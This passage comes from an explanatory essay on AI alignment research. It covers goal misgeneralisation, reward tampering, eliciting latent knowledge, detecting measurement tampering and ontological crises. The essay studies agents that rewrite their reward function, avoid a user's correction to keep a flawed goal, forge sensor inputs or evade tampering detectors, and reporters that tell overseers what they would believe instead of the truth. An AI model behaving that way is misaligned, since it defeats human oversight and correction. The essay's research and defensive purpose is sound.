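The agent with the bad guide does worse than a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that comparing an agent with the best possible one doesn't show whether it did any harm. They suggest first comparing it with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. A CoinRun agent that misses the coin earns nothing, the same as no agent at all, whereas the agent with the bad guide ends up below zero. To judge the scale of the harm, they also compare the result with the value of a very simple course of events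 that has nothing to do with what people want. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than no robot, but still far better than that.

Shah and colleagues' other example uses Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. They gave it a prompt containing an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known, along with ten dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. Every expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for both values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When there were no unknowns, it still asked a question, such as "What's 6?" when the user wanted the value of 6 + 2. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralised goal as asking at least one question before answering.

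Here the ten dialogues took the place of training with rewards. All were correct, but none showed what to do when there was nothing to ask. Shah and colleagues chose the dialogues to leave out that case, so the example shows that the mistake can happen but not how common it is.

### "Plus" and "quus"

Kripke discussed the general problem in a later book, *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic asks how she knows that "plus" meant addition when she used it in the past. Perhaps it meant *quus*, where x quus y is x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Her earlier sums all fit both rules, but if she meant quus, she should now answer 5.

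The CoinRun agent's training had the same gap. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" agreed in all 100,000 training levels, and a million more levels of that kind would not have distinguished them. A third goal, "reach the coin in these 100,000 levels and avoid it in all others", also agreed with them in those levels, and is closer to quus. The reward function does reward reaching the coin in the test levels, but training never applied it there.

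Kripke's sceptic goes further and denies that there is any fact about which rule she meant. Kripke therefore thinks it doesn't help to say that addition is simpler, because simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses only if there is a fact about which one is true. By contrast, a trained network's weights determine how it will act in a new level, so there is a fact about whether it will go for the coin, although we can't tell from the training rewards. Whether the network has learned the *right* rule depends on what the designers intended, which may itself be unsettled, as with the yellow line.

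Many rules can fit the same training data while rewarding different things. In another example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. Alice subtracts 1 point for each unit of cost, 5 for a stop and 3 for a night flight. The assistant has learned to *add* 1 point for each unit of cost, subtract 5 for a stop and *add* 2 for a night flight.

| Flight | Cost | Stops | Time | Score for Alice | Score for the assistant |
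|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, A | 7 | 0 | Night | −10 | 9 |
| Training, B | 4 | 1 | Night | −12 | 1 |
| Training, C | 8 | 1 | Day | −13 | 3 |
| New, D | 4 | 0 | Day | −4 | 4 |
| New, E | 9 | 0 | Night | −12 | 11 |

Flight A ranks first under both sets of scores, and both give the same result for the other training choice. Alice dislikes stops so much that her training choices reveal little about her other preferences. In an invented new case, she wants the cheap daytime flight, but the assistant books the expensive one at night.

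*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general proof. Suppose two goals have the same best policies in every training environment, but in some new environment every policy that is best for the wrong goal does very badly on the right one. If we know only that a training method produces a capable agent with a best policy in training, we can't rule out that the agent pursues the wrong goal. Like the quus example, the proof shows that a bad rule fits the evidence, but not how likely the method is to produce such an agent.

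### What inductive bias adds

A learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to favour some rules over others that fit the training data equally well. In neural networks, this bias usually excludes rules like quus, so no one expects an agent to learn to avoid coins after level 100,000. But it doesn't exclude "go right". Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that depend on simpler features than the intended goal, or that the agents achieve more often. For example, an agent collects keys more often than it opens chests. They compare this with human evolution, which selected people for how many descendants they had but produced people who mostly care about other things, such as food and love.

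That account is plausible, but it's easier to apply after seeing what an agent did than before. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict what agents would pursue. They trained 108 agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained most of them on another object as well. They tested each agent on pairs of objects, sometimes with colours or shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first. The choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a single score for each agent, and these scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs they had held back.

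Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had followed colour when it chose the yellow gem. Both results may be right, because the two studies used different networks and objects, and Langosco and colleagues tested only one pair of objects. But the difference means that designers can't rely on a rule of thumb about which feature a network will learn to pursue.

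In Brown and Young's model of how these preferences form, each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training on an object raises both values until they add up to a target, and the more noticeable feature's value rises faster. Suppose the target is 1 and the shape's value rises four times as fast as the colour's. After training on a red cross, red is worth 0.2 and cross 0.8. The agent then trains on a black cross. Cross is already worth 0.8, so the two values can rise by only 0.2 in total, and black gets 0.04 of that. Red is still worth 0.2, so the agent should prefer a red ring to a black one, even though it trained on black more recently.

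The real agents showed both effects, with old values surviving later training and limiting the growth of new ones. The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained on a single object, it still predicted the choices of agents trained on two. This is promising, but all the agents were small networks in mazes, and a version of the model that ignored the order of training did almost as well.

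### Why rare cases can go unlearned

In most of the examples so far, training included no cases that separate the two goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when such cases are present but rare. In its main example, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze, and the proxy goal is to reach that corner.

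Levels differ in whether pursuing the proxy could lead an agent away from the true goal. In a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. In a *C-distinguishing* level, some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best true return. In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of later use, and the remaining levels are non-distinguishing. The shift is worrying when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

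Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner then averages at least 0.99. A clumsy mouse that looks for the cheese and finds it 98.5% of the time, wherever it is, averages 0.985. Training for the highest average return therefore favours the mouse that ignores the cheese over the clumsy one. A perfect cheese-finder would score 1, but real training stops short of the optimum, and here training that stops 0.01 short can produce a mouse with the wrong goal.

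Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if training can stop anywhere within ε of the best average return, and α is no larger than ε, then training can produce an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly after the shift and falls more than βC short of the best true return. Such an agent loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the allowed ε.

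Their alternative is to judge a policy π by its worst level. Write G(π, θ) for its regret in level θ, the shortfall from the best return possible there. *Minimax-regret* training looks for the policy that achieves

min over π of max over θ of G(π, θ).

The mouse that runs to the corner has a worst-case regret of 1, however rare the levels where it fails, compared with 0.015 for the clumsy one. If the agent can see which level it's in, some policy is best in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so in any mixture of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy that is safe under every possible shift must be a minimax-regret policy. When the agent can't see everything about the level, the guarantee is weaker, because even the best policy may have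 some regret.

Measuring the worst case by regret instead of return makes it possible to tell the two mice apart. If walls surround the cheese in one level, every policy gets a return of 0 there, so the worst-case return is 0 for both mice. Their regret in that level is also 0, because no policy could do better, so any difference in their worst-case regret comes from levels where the cheese is within reach.

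### What the experiments found

Exact minimax-regret training isn't practical, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested approximations. During training, a second program, the adversary, stores levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and has the agent practise on them. The PLR method only replays randomly sampled levels, while ACCEL also makes small random edits to them. The researchers compared both with ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels in three games: cheese in a corner, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

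Ordinary training led to the wrong goal in the corner and key games until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1% was enough for it to teach the right goal. Langosco and colleagues found that 2% was enough in CoinRun, but they didn't try smaller shares. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1%, and some did so with even fewer. The adversary usually gave the agent far more distinguishing levels than it would have met by chance.

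The best results came from ACCEL when a separate program calculated the highest possible return in each level. This combination worked well in all three games, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was a distinguishing one. In the main experiments, the adversary could not find distinguishing levels if the original mix had none, because its edits could not turn an ordinary level into one. When the researchers allowed edits that could, ACCEL sometimes avoided the wrong goal even without distinguishing levels in the original mix.

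Most real tasks have no program that can calculate the best return, so the adversary has to estimate it, for instance from the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level. In keys and chests, ACCEL did worse with this estimate than ordinary training. Suppose a level has ten keys and three chests, and the agent has never opened more than one chest. Its best and usual returns are both 1, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 2. The adversary drops the level even though the agent has a lot to learn from it.

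Regret is still hard to estimate. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments because it requires the best policy, and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) focuses on better approximations. The adversary is therefore optimising a proxy for regret, with the usual risk that it will pick levels where the estimate is wrong.

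*Dreaming in Code* instead chooses levels that the agent sometimes solves but has not mastered. This doesn't require knowing the best possible return, but it may be a poor way to correct a wrong goal. A mouse that always runs to the corner never reaches cheese elsewhere, so the method would pass over those levels as too hard. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied this method's effect on goal misgeneralisation.

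The guarantee also requires that the reward be correct in the distinguishing levels and that designers can train on them. These levels are often unusual, which is where a hand-written reward is most likely to be wrong, like the one that didn't mention lava. An adversary that searches for high regret may well lead the agent to them. If the cause of a later failure lies outside the levels the adversary can produce, as a pandemic would for Alice's scheduler, minimax-regret training offers no protection.

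### Is the reward ever the agent's target?

Some people object to the idea that training "fails" to give the agent its reward as a goal, because it was never doing that in the first place. The alignment researcher Alex Turner made this argument in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In common training methods, after an agent takes action a in state s, its weights change by an amount proportional to

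A ∇log π(a | s),

where A is how much better things went than expected. A good result makes the action more likely next time, along with whatever tendencies produced it. Nothing in this formula requires the agent to represent the reward or to want it. The CoinRun agent's input was an image of the game, and the reward wasn't in it.

The experiments support this view. Langosco and colleagues' agents had a second network, the *critic*, which learned to predict future reward and so was the part of the system most likely to represent it. But the critic gave high values to images from the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The agent with the bad guide received its past rewards as input and still didn't act on them.

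The objection seems largely right about how training works, but goal misgeneralisation doesn't depend on the agent pursuing reward. Shah and colleagues define it by comparing what the agent does in a new situation with what the designers wanted, and they don't require the agent to represent any goal internally. If anything, the objection explains why the problem arises, since training strengthens whatever tendencies happened to produce reward, and "go right" produced it every time. The objection also doesn't affect the minimax-regret guarantee, which limits how badly the agent can behave regardless of its internal workings. An agent could still come to pursue its reward signal, like the one that uses a delusion box, because the objection only denies that this happens automatically.

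### Are goals in the agent or in the observer?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the CoinRun agent as going to the coin's original location. That description fits the main experiment, but so does "keep moving right". To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through each time, even though its critic gave the highest value to standing next to the wall. The actor and the critic therefore seemed to have different goals, neither of which was the coin.

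Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no experiment can objectively settle whether an agent has a goal or which goal it has. They mainly criticise a measure that treats behaviour as directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict it by assuming the agent is optimising for that goal. If a maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. If there is cheese and the mouse runs to it, the mouse may want that piece, any cheese or any food. However precisely we state a goal, we could always add another condition that fits the behaviour equally well.

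Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the agent doesn't avoid the difficulty. Researchers can train a classifier to detect goals in a network's internal activity, but they first have to decide which systems to use as examples of having a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness only shows how well a chosen model fits a system.

Behaviour is always consistent with more than one goal. The observer who dyed Fred's food had this problem, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other goals might explain what their agents did. But behaviour can still rule out some of the descriptions an observer tries. If the agent's goal had been to go to the coin's old location, it would have stopped at the wall, and it didn't. Brown and Young's scores could also have failed to predict the choices they had held back, but the scores mostly predicted them correctly.

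The failure itself doesn't depend on the description either. Anyone can count how often the agent misses the coin, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorems concern only policies and their returns. The choice of description matters more when designers have to decide whether an agent lacks a skill or has the wrong goal, because the repairs differ. Under Shah and colleagues' test of capability, the agent already had the skill if a few extra training levels with the coin in other places are enough to make it collect the coin. This test helps designers tell the two problems apart, but someone still has to decide how many levels count as "a few".

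## Can a goal be attached to the cause of a measurement?

The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal, but it couldn't tamper with its reward. Some agents can act on their sensors, the people who label their examples, or the channel that carries their reward. Such an agent can score well by changing the measurement without achieving anything else. To prevent this, designers would like to give it an *environmental goal*, which is a goal about what causes the measurement.

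### From the strawberry to the button

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes a system whose task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. To teach it the concept, one person places objects on the pedestal, and a second person, the observer, presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry. This resembles the apricot on a plate, but here the presses are labels from which the system has to learn what a strawberry is. A chain of causes leads to each press:

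strawberry farm → strawberry → strawberry on the pedestal → observer sees it → observer judges it to be a strawberry → button press.

In training, "comes from a strawberry farm", "makes the observer think of a strawberry" and "leads to a button press" all sort the objects about as well as "strawberry" does, because these events nearly always occur together. The descriptions pick out different objects once the system can make things itself, such as a plastic strawberry that fools the observer or a small robot that pushes the button.

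Arbital argues that the later links should fit the labels *better* than the fruit does, because people make mistakes. If the observer slips and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, no fact about strawberries explains that label, but a concept about the button fits it. In the invented example below, imitations fool the observer 6 times in 1,000 and her hand slips 4 times.

| Concept | Labels it matches, out of 1,000 |
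|---|---|
| There is a strawberry on the pedestal | 990 |
| The observer believes there is a strawberry | 996 |
| Something presses the button | 1,000 |

A learner that favours simple concepts might still settle on the fruit, since a strawberry is easier to model than a person. But that advantage is fixed, while the evidence from mistakes grows with the number of labels. If 1% of labels are wrong, a learner that treats the mistakes as random needs about 0.08 bits per label to record them (−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01), while one that can predict every mistake needs none. So if a model of the observer and the button takes 200 more bits to write down than a model of the fruit, it becomes the shorter explanation after about 2,500 labels.

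No real system could predict every labeling mistake, so the change would come later than that, but it would come sooner in a system that understood people better. The wrong concept might therefore replace the right one only after the developers had finished testing a less capable version. With perfect labels, the concepts would fit the labels equally well, so the labels would give no reason to prefer the strawberry.

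Experiments make the problem worse. If the system tests its idea of a strawberry by making a plastic one, the observer mistakes it for a real one and presses the button, which confirms the wrong concept. Arbital suggests that the system should instead describe the possible concepts and ask which one people meant. Another suggestion is to keep the system's plans close to the training examples, for instance by having it buy the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. Designers could also forbid concepts that involve the observer or the button, but a sufficiently complicated concept of the object's appearance could amount to a model of what fools the observer. Limiting the concept's complexity might prevent that, though it might also stop the system from learning about unusual real strawberries.

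### Predicting the reward or using it

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski begins with agents that predict their reward and choose the plan with the highest total. If Rₜ is the reward function in place at time t and sₜ is the state, such an agent maximises the expected value of

Σ Rₜ(sₜ).

Suppose an agent that maximizes total reward can get 0.9 a step for ten steps by fetching strawberries, or 1 a step by rewriting its reward function to return 1 whatever happens. Rewriting gives 10 and fetching gives 9, so it rewrites the function. *Embedded Agency* considers a reward device that punishes attempts to modify it. This might deter a weak agent, but an agent that could disable the device before being punished would still gain by doing so.

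An *observation-utility* agent, a design by Daniel Dewey, scores the predicted outcomes of its plans with the function it has now. At time k, it maximises

Σ Rₖ(sₜ).

If the agent rewrote its function, the pedestal would stay empty. The present function scores an empty pedestal at 0, so the agent fetches strawberries instead. *Embedded Agency* notes that an agent that predicts reward can work against one safeguard after another, but this problem disappears when the agent judges plans by its present function.

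The two formulas correspond to a non-rigid and a rigid reading of "the reward function". The first agent maximises the output of whatever function fits that description at each later time, while the second maximises the output of the function it has now, in every future it considers. This is probably the clearest case in which rigid reference removes a failure. It works because the agent already contains the function, so it can identify the function much more easily than it could identify a strawberry.

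Demski calls the temptation to seize the reward channel the "easy problem of wireheading". In the hard problem, the agent's function refers to something it can manipulate, such as how much people like its plan. (An agent could then change what people like.)

### When the reward function needs correcting

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse the same design, which they call *current-reward-function optimisation* and credit to Jürgen Schmidhuber. On a rigid reading, the goal is defined by the reward function the agent uses now, but a user may replace that function later, and the agent may or may not plan for that.

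Their example is a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. With D diamonds and K rocks there, the reward is

θ_D D + θ_K K.

The user wants diamonds, but the two weights, θ_D and θ_K, are initially set to reward rocks instead. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects both weights. If it steps on a weight's square, that weight switches between −1 and 1. Everitt and colleagues work out what an optimal agent of each design would do.

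| Design | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Predicts its reward | Sets both weights to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current function and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its current function and ignores later changes to it | Meets the user and then collects diamonds |

The second agent preserves the designers' mistake, like the robot that fetched gin because its jar had held gin. If it let the user correct the weights, its later actions would no longer serve its current function. The third agent plans as if it will always follow its current function, so it sees no advantage in either avoiding or seeking correction. It meets the user only because the user stands on its route, and it would do nothing to protect a good function from accidental damage. Everitt and colleagues therefore recommend choosing between these designs based on whether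 protecting the function matters more than being able to change it.

The third design provably gives the agent no reason to influence its reward function if two assumptions hold. The function must score only the state of the world, and it must affect the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption fails if others can read the function, and the agent might then change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

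Two other designs let an agent plan for corrections without resisting them. One, the *direct-learning* agent, treats the intended reward function as a latent variable and the user's messages as evidence about it. Forging a message would not change what the user wants, so the agent has a reason to influence the messages only if this makes them more informative. That could still go badly, for example if the agent interrogated the user. The designer also has to specify how messages relate to what the user wants, and a mistake in that specification could lead the agent to trust a corrupted message or ignore a good one.

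A *counterfactual* agent uses the reward function that the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. It takes "the reward function the user chose" to mean the user's choice in a possible world where the agent left the user alone. Its actions in the actual world can't change that choice. But it has to predict the other world accurately, and it may ignore a correction that the user would make only in the actual world.

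### Real functions and fake inputs

None of these protections for the reward function protects its input. If the function scores camera images, the agent can put a picture of a strawberry in front of the camera, and its current reward function will give that plan the highest score. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a fault in its satellite receiver. The fault feeds the unchanged reward function false information that the car has arrived, so the car stops driving.

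An agent that shares its sensors with the reward function loses information it needs for acting when it forges the input. It avoids this loss if the reward function has a sensor of its own.

Demski discusses a system that learns to recognise bridge-building from examples and could fool itself by playing a video. Its designers could add the video as a negative example, but they couldn't list every other trick in advance, especially if the agent kept learning while the classifier stayed fixed.

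His alternative is *model-utility learning*. The system first learns a model of the world by predicting its observations, without a goal. A separate classifier then learns which *states of that model* contain a properly built bridge. When the agent considers playing a video of a bridge, its model represents a screen and no bridge, so the classifier rejects the plan because the bridge is missing, even if nobody has ever labelled a screen.

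Everitt and colleagues analyse a similar proposal by Bill Hibbard, in which the reward depends on the agent's beliefs. They argue that the proposal works in a version of the grid where the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view. The agent saw the real diamonds before it altered anything and can clear its view later, so keeping track of them helps its model make accurate predictions.

The proposal requires that observations sometimes reveal whether the agent has done the task, since otherwise a model trained to predict them need not represent the task. It also requires the reward function to read the agent's beliefs correctly, which becomes harder if the agent's concepts change as it learns.

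### Labels as part of the world

A good model of the world also includes the people who labelled the examples, so the classifier could learn the concept "situations that people recorded as positive examples for this system". Demski points out that this concept fits the labels at least as well as "bridge" does, and that negative examples can't rule it out. The concept is defined by the labels, so it matches whatever label people give a new example.

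This makes the problem worse than in CoinRun, where a few levels with the coin elsewhere could separate "reach the coin" from "go right". No correctly labelled example could separate "bridge" from "labelled as a bridge", and a mislabelled one would favour "labelled as a bridge". The difficulty also resembles the qua problem, but here the labels leave open which link in the causal chain people mean.

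Demski's argument shows that the rival concept, "labelled as a bridge", fits the examples, but not how often a system would learn it. A learner's inductive bias may exclude it, as it excludes quus. But the rival is less contrived than quus, because a system that predicts people well already needs a concept of what they label. A commenter on Demski's post thinks an agent with this concept might look for sights that people would have added to the examples.

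Demski suggests separating the two concepts by asking people about imagined situations. In his third approach, *human hypothesis evaluation*, the system might describe a world where a bridge spans a river and no people exist. This counts as a bridge under the intended concept but not under the rival, because nobody in that world labelled anything. If people answer that it is a bridge, they rule out the rival concept.

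Judging a situation from outside it is also useful more widely. Citing earlier work on corrupted reward channels, *Embedded Agency* explains that in ordinary reinforcement learning, feedback about a state comes from that state itself, so corruption in a state can inflate that state's own score. With *decoupled* feedback, information about a state comes from other states, so an agent may learn the right values even if some feedback is corrupt.

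Demski compares having humans evaluate hypotheses to *approval-directed* agents, which choose each action for the approval it would receive rather than planning to maximise their total approval. Both designs give people more of the work. An approval-directed agent needs a trustworthy model of how people judge, and it may be less competitive than agents that plan ahead.

Human hypothesis evaluation depends on people understanding what the system asks them. A description of a bridge is easy to follow, but an advanced system's model may involve materials or mechanisms that nobody has a word for, and a misleading summary of them would get a misleading answer. The imaginary worlds also can't rule out another rival hypothesis, that the goal is "whatever a person would call a bridge after reading this description", because it agrees with every answer people give, even when the description has misled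 them.

### The diamond and the two reporters

Paul Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra described this difficulty in a 2021 report on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a system to report what it knows. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on the diamond through a camera. Some sequences of actions leave the camera showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. To predict the camera's images well, the AI may have to represent the theft internally.

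Developers would like to train a *reporter*, a component that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", but they can train it only on cases where they know the answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises the two reporters that might result. A *direct translator* reports what the AI represents, while a *human simulator* reports what a human judge would conclude from the limited evidence available.

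| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there and visible | Yes | Yes |
| The diamond is gone and the camera shows an empty vault | No | No |
| The diamond is gone and the camera shows a diamond | No | Yes |

The developers can label the first two cases confidently, but those cases don't distinguish the reporters. If a case of the third kind gets into the training data and the developers are fooled, they label it "yes" and reward the simulator. Better cameras would help with some of these cases, but an AI that could fool those cameras too would present the same problem.

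*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of a weather reporter to explain why correct feedback isn't enough. The system receives measurements of temperature, rain and wind, and somebody asks it whether the sun was shining. Its developers have only the same measurements, so they can't reward it for being right about the sun. They could give perfect feedback on every question they can check and still produce a system that gives whatever answer an evaluator would accept.

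The AI can know more than people even when both have the same data. In another example, people receive a drone's laser scans but can't interpret them, while the AI uses the same scans to judge the shapes of objects.

The paper's proof that training can't rule out a wrong goal also applies to honesty, so feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest reporter. The proof doesn't exclude a method that usually works because networks happen to learn the translator more easily, or methods that use the network's internal activity. That activity often contains the truth. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work by Mallen and Belrose in which *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's activity, recovered correct answers even when the model's outputs were wrong. But researchers usually train a probe on cases whose answers they know, so it too could learn to read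 off what a human would believe instead of what is true.

### Detecting tampering without labelled examples

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns part of this problem into a test for language models. Each case has several yes-or-no measurements meant to show whether some outcome occurred. When every measurement is positive, a detector has to decide whether the outcome really occurred or something tampered with the measurements.

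The researchers wrote or generated the tampered cases themselves. They divided the data into a *trusted* set, where the measurements always match the truth, and a wider *untrusted* set, where they sometimes don't. A detector can train on both sets, but without the true answers for the untrusted one. In practice, the trusted set might come from an AI's early training, when people still understood what it was doing.

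In the table, reliability is how often the outcome really occurred in untrusted training cases where all measurements were positive. The last column scores how well the model predicts whether all measurements will be positive. The score is the chance that the model rates a random case where they were all positive above a random case where they were not, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

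| Task | Training cases | Reliability | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a program leave the diamond in a simulated vault? | 25,000 | 80% | 0.93 |
| Does an AI in a story really reach its profit target? | 3,825 | 55% | 0.91 |
| Does a text meet a given condition? | 5,313 | 91% | 0.75 |
| Is a program that may pass its tests correct? | 113,560 | 89% | 0.80 |

A detector trained only on the trusted set can learn either "the diamond is there" or "the measurements are positive", since both fit that set perfectly. Roger and colleagues looked for extra evidence in the untrusted set. One technique uses cases where the measurements disagree, which suggests that something interfered with only some of them. A probe is trained to separate these cases from trusted ones, then applied to cases where all the measurements agree. Another technique trains a probe to tell trusted successes from untrusted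 ones, in the hope that tampered cases differ more from trusted cases than genuine successes do. A third removes the direction in the network's activity that best tracks the measurements, then trains a probe on what remains.

The technique based on disagreement depends on tampering attempts that partly fail, so a more capable agent would leave less evidence for the detector to learn from. Suppose an agent tries to tamper with three measurements and succeeds with each independently half the time. It succeeds with all three in 1/8 of attempts and with only one or two in 6/8, so there are six partial failures for each complete success. If it succeeds with each 99% of the time, there is about one partial failure for every 33 complete successes.

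On the diamond task, four techniques beat the simple baselines. On the stories, the disagreement probe did best, while some simpler methods rated the tampered cases as more genuine than the real ones. According to the paper's discussion, the best techniques on these two tasks almost matched a probe trained on the true answers, but according to its detailed results, they fell well short. On the text task, the disagreement probe beat the simple baselines by a smaller margin. No technique clearly beat the baselines on program correctness, the most realistic of the four tasks.

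The text and program tasks contain no cases where a failed attempt leaves strong evidence of tampering. That may explain the weaker results on those tasks, although the models also predicted the measurements less well there. Roger and colleagues used models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, so their results are not estimates of what detectors can do now. They also didn't train any agent to evade a detector. If developers rewarded an agent for passing a detector, the detector's score would become another proxy, and optimisation would favour tampering that the detector missed.

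Detecting tampering may still be easier than getting a system to reveal everything it knows. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, by the benchmark's developers, relates detection to the broader problem of training a strong model on labels from a weaker one, and suggests that detection is more likely to be solved. Having multiple measurements seems a good reason for some optimism, since a forger has to make them all agree.

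### Newer approaches

Later work tries to learn more than one interpretation of the data, or to train a model to answer as if better oversight were available. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where a misleading feature matches the truth in every labelled example, as the measurements do in the trusted set. Its method, ACE, learns a set of concepts that fit the labels but disagree on some new cases. In the vault example, one concept might track whether the diamond is present and another whether the camera shows it. The disagreement would show designers that their labels were ambiguous, but they would still need a way to choose the right concept.

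*Split Personality Training* trains a second persona inside the model. The persona has direct access to the model's internal activity, which other methods train an external decoder to interpret, so it could have information that an outside judge lacks. But if its training rewards only answers that people can check, the persona could still learn to simulate those people.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, developers tell the model during training how good the oversight is, using evaluators that range from weak to strong. After training, they ask it to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. If stronger evaluators gave answers closer to the truth in training, the model might extend that pattern to cases that no human evaluator could judge. It might also only learn to imitate a somewhat more careful person, who would still miss the theft if the camera showed a diamond. Both patterns fit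 the evaluators used in training, so to tell which one the model had learned, developers would need a case whose true answer they had found independently.

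## What happens when the description's terms stop fitting the world?

A goal about the cause of a measurement works only if the agent's model of the world contains that cause. But models improve, and a better one may not contain the things the goal refers to. A model's *ontology* is the set of kinds of things it represents as real.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, where atoms are neither basic nor clearly separate objects, and its goal has nothing to refer to in the new model. A goal about the agent's own inputs would avoid this problem, because the possible inputs stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects that option because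 the agent might tamper with its inputs.

### The diamond maximiser

Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* poses the problem of describing a program that, given almost unlimited computing power, would make as much diamond as physically possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and the program is scored on how many there are and how long they stay bonded. This goal is about as clear as a goal can be, so any remaining difficulty can't come from the complexity of human values.

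Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. These programs have no common format, so nobody could write a rule that finds the diamonds in all of them. The article therefore uses a variant, AIXI-atomic, that considers only universes made of classical atoms, as in the physics of 1900. Each atom has a type, such as carbon, so the amount of diamond in any future the agent considers is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms.

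Suppose this agent runs in our universe and its experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects. A person who wanted diamonds would conclude that a carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons, and keep trying to make diamonds. AIXI-atomic can't do this, because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. Its simplest remaining explanation is a classical universe containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to make diamonds in that imaginary classical universe, and it's unclear what this would lead it to do in ours.

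Letting the agent consider quantum universes wouldn't be enough. If its counting rule finds no type-6 atoms in them, it scores them all at 0. Let p be the probability that the agent still gives to classical universes, and D(a) the amount of diamond it expects there after action a. The action is then worth

pD(a) + (1 − p) × 0 = pD(a).

The same action is best whether p is one half or one in a billion, so when p is one in a billion, the agent plans entirely for a world it almost certainly doesn't live in.

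On Kripke's and Putnam's view, the word "carbon" still referred to the same substance after people discovered atomic nuclei. The agent's goal, however, was a rule about type-6 objects in its model, and those no longer correspond to carbon. Arbital calls attaching the goal to the new model *utility rebinding*. According to Arbital, there is no known general formula for it.

One suggestion is for the agent to search each new model for structures that match the terms of its goal. Carbon might show up as a thing made of three kinds of smaller things, six of each, and joined to four similar things in a tetrahedron. The agent could ask its programmers about doubtful matches, but it would have to find the programmers in the new model too, and its old model may have described them as made of classical atoms.

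A commenter on the page argues that the problem arises because the toy example tempts people to write a definition of diamond directly into the agent's ontology. An agent that had learned what "programmer" means from experience could repeat the same learning process under a new physical theory. This seems a good reason not to write such definitions by hand. But examples can fit several concepts, as the strawberry labels did, and a new model may change which of those concepts is simplest for the learner. According to Arbital, trouble is also likely well before an AI discovers new physics, because a system may reorganise its model just to make its calculations faster. The designers would then be unable to locate carbon in the model, even though they know exactly what it is.

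### Light water and heavy water

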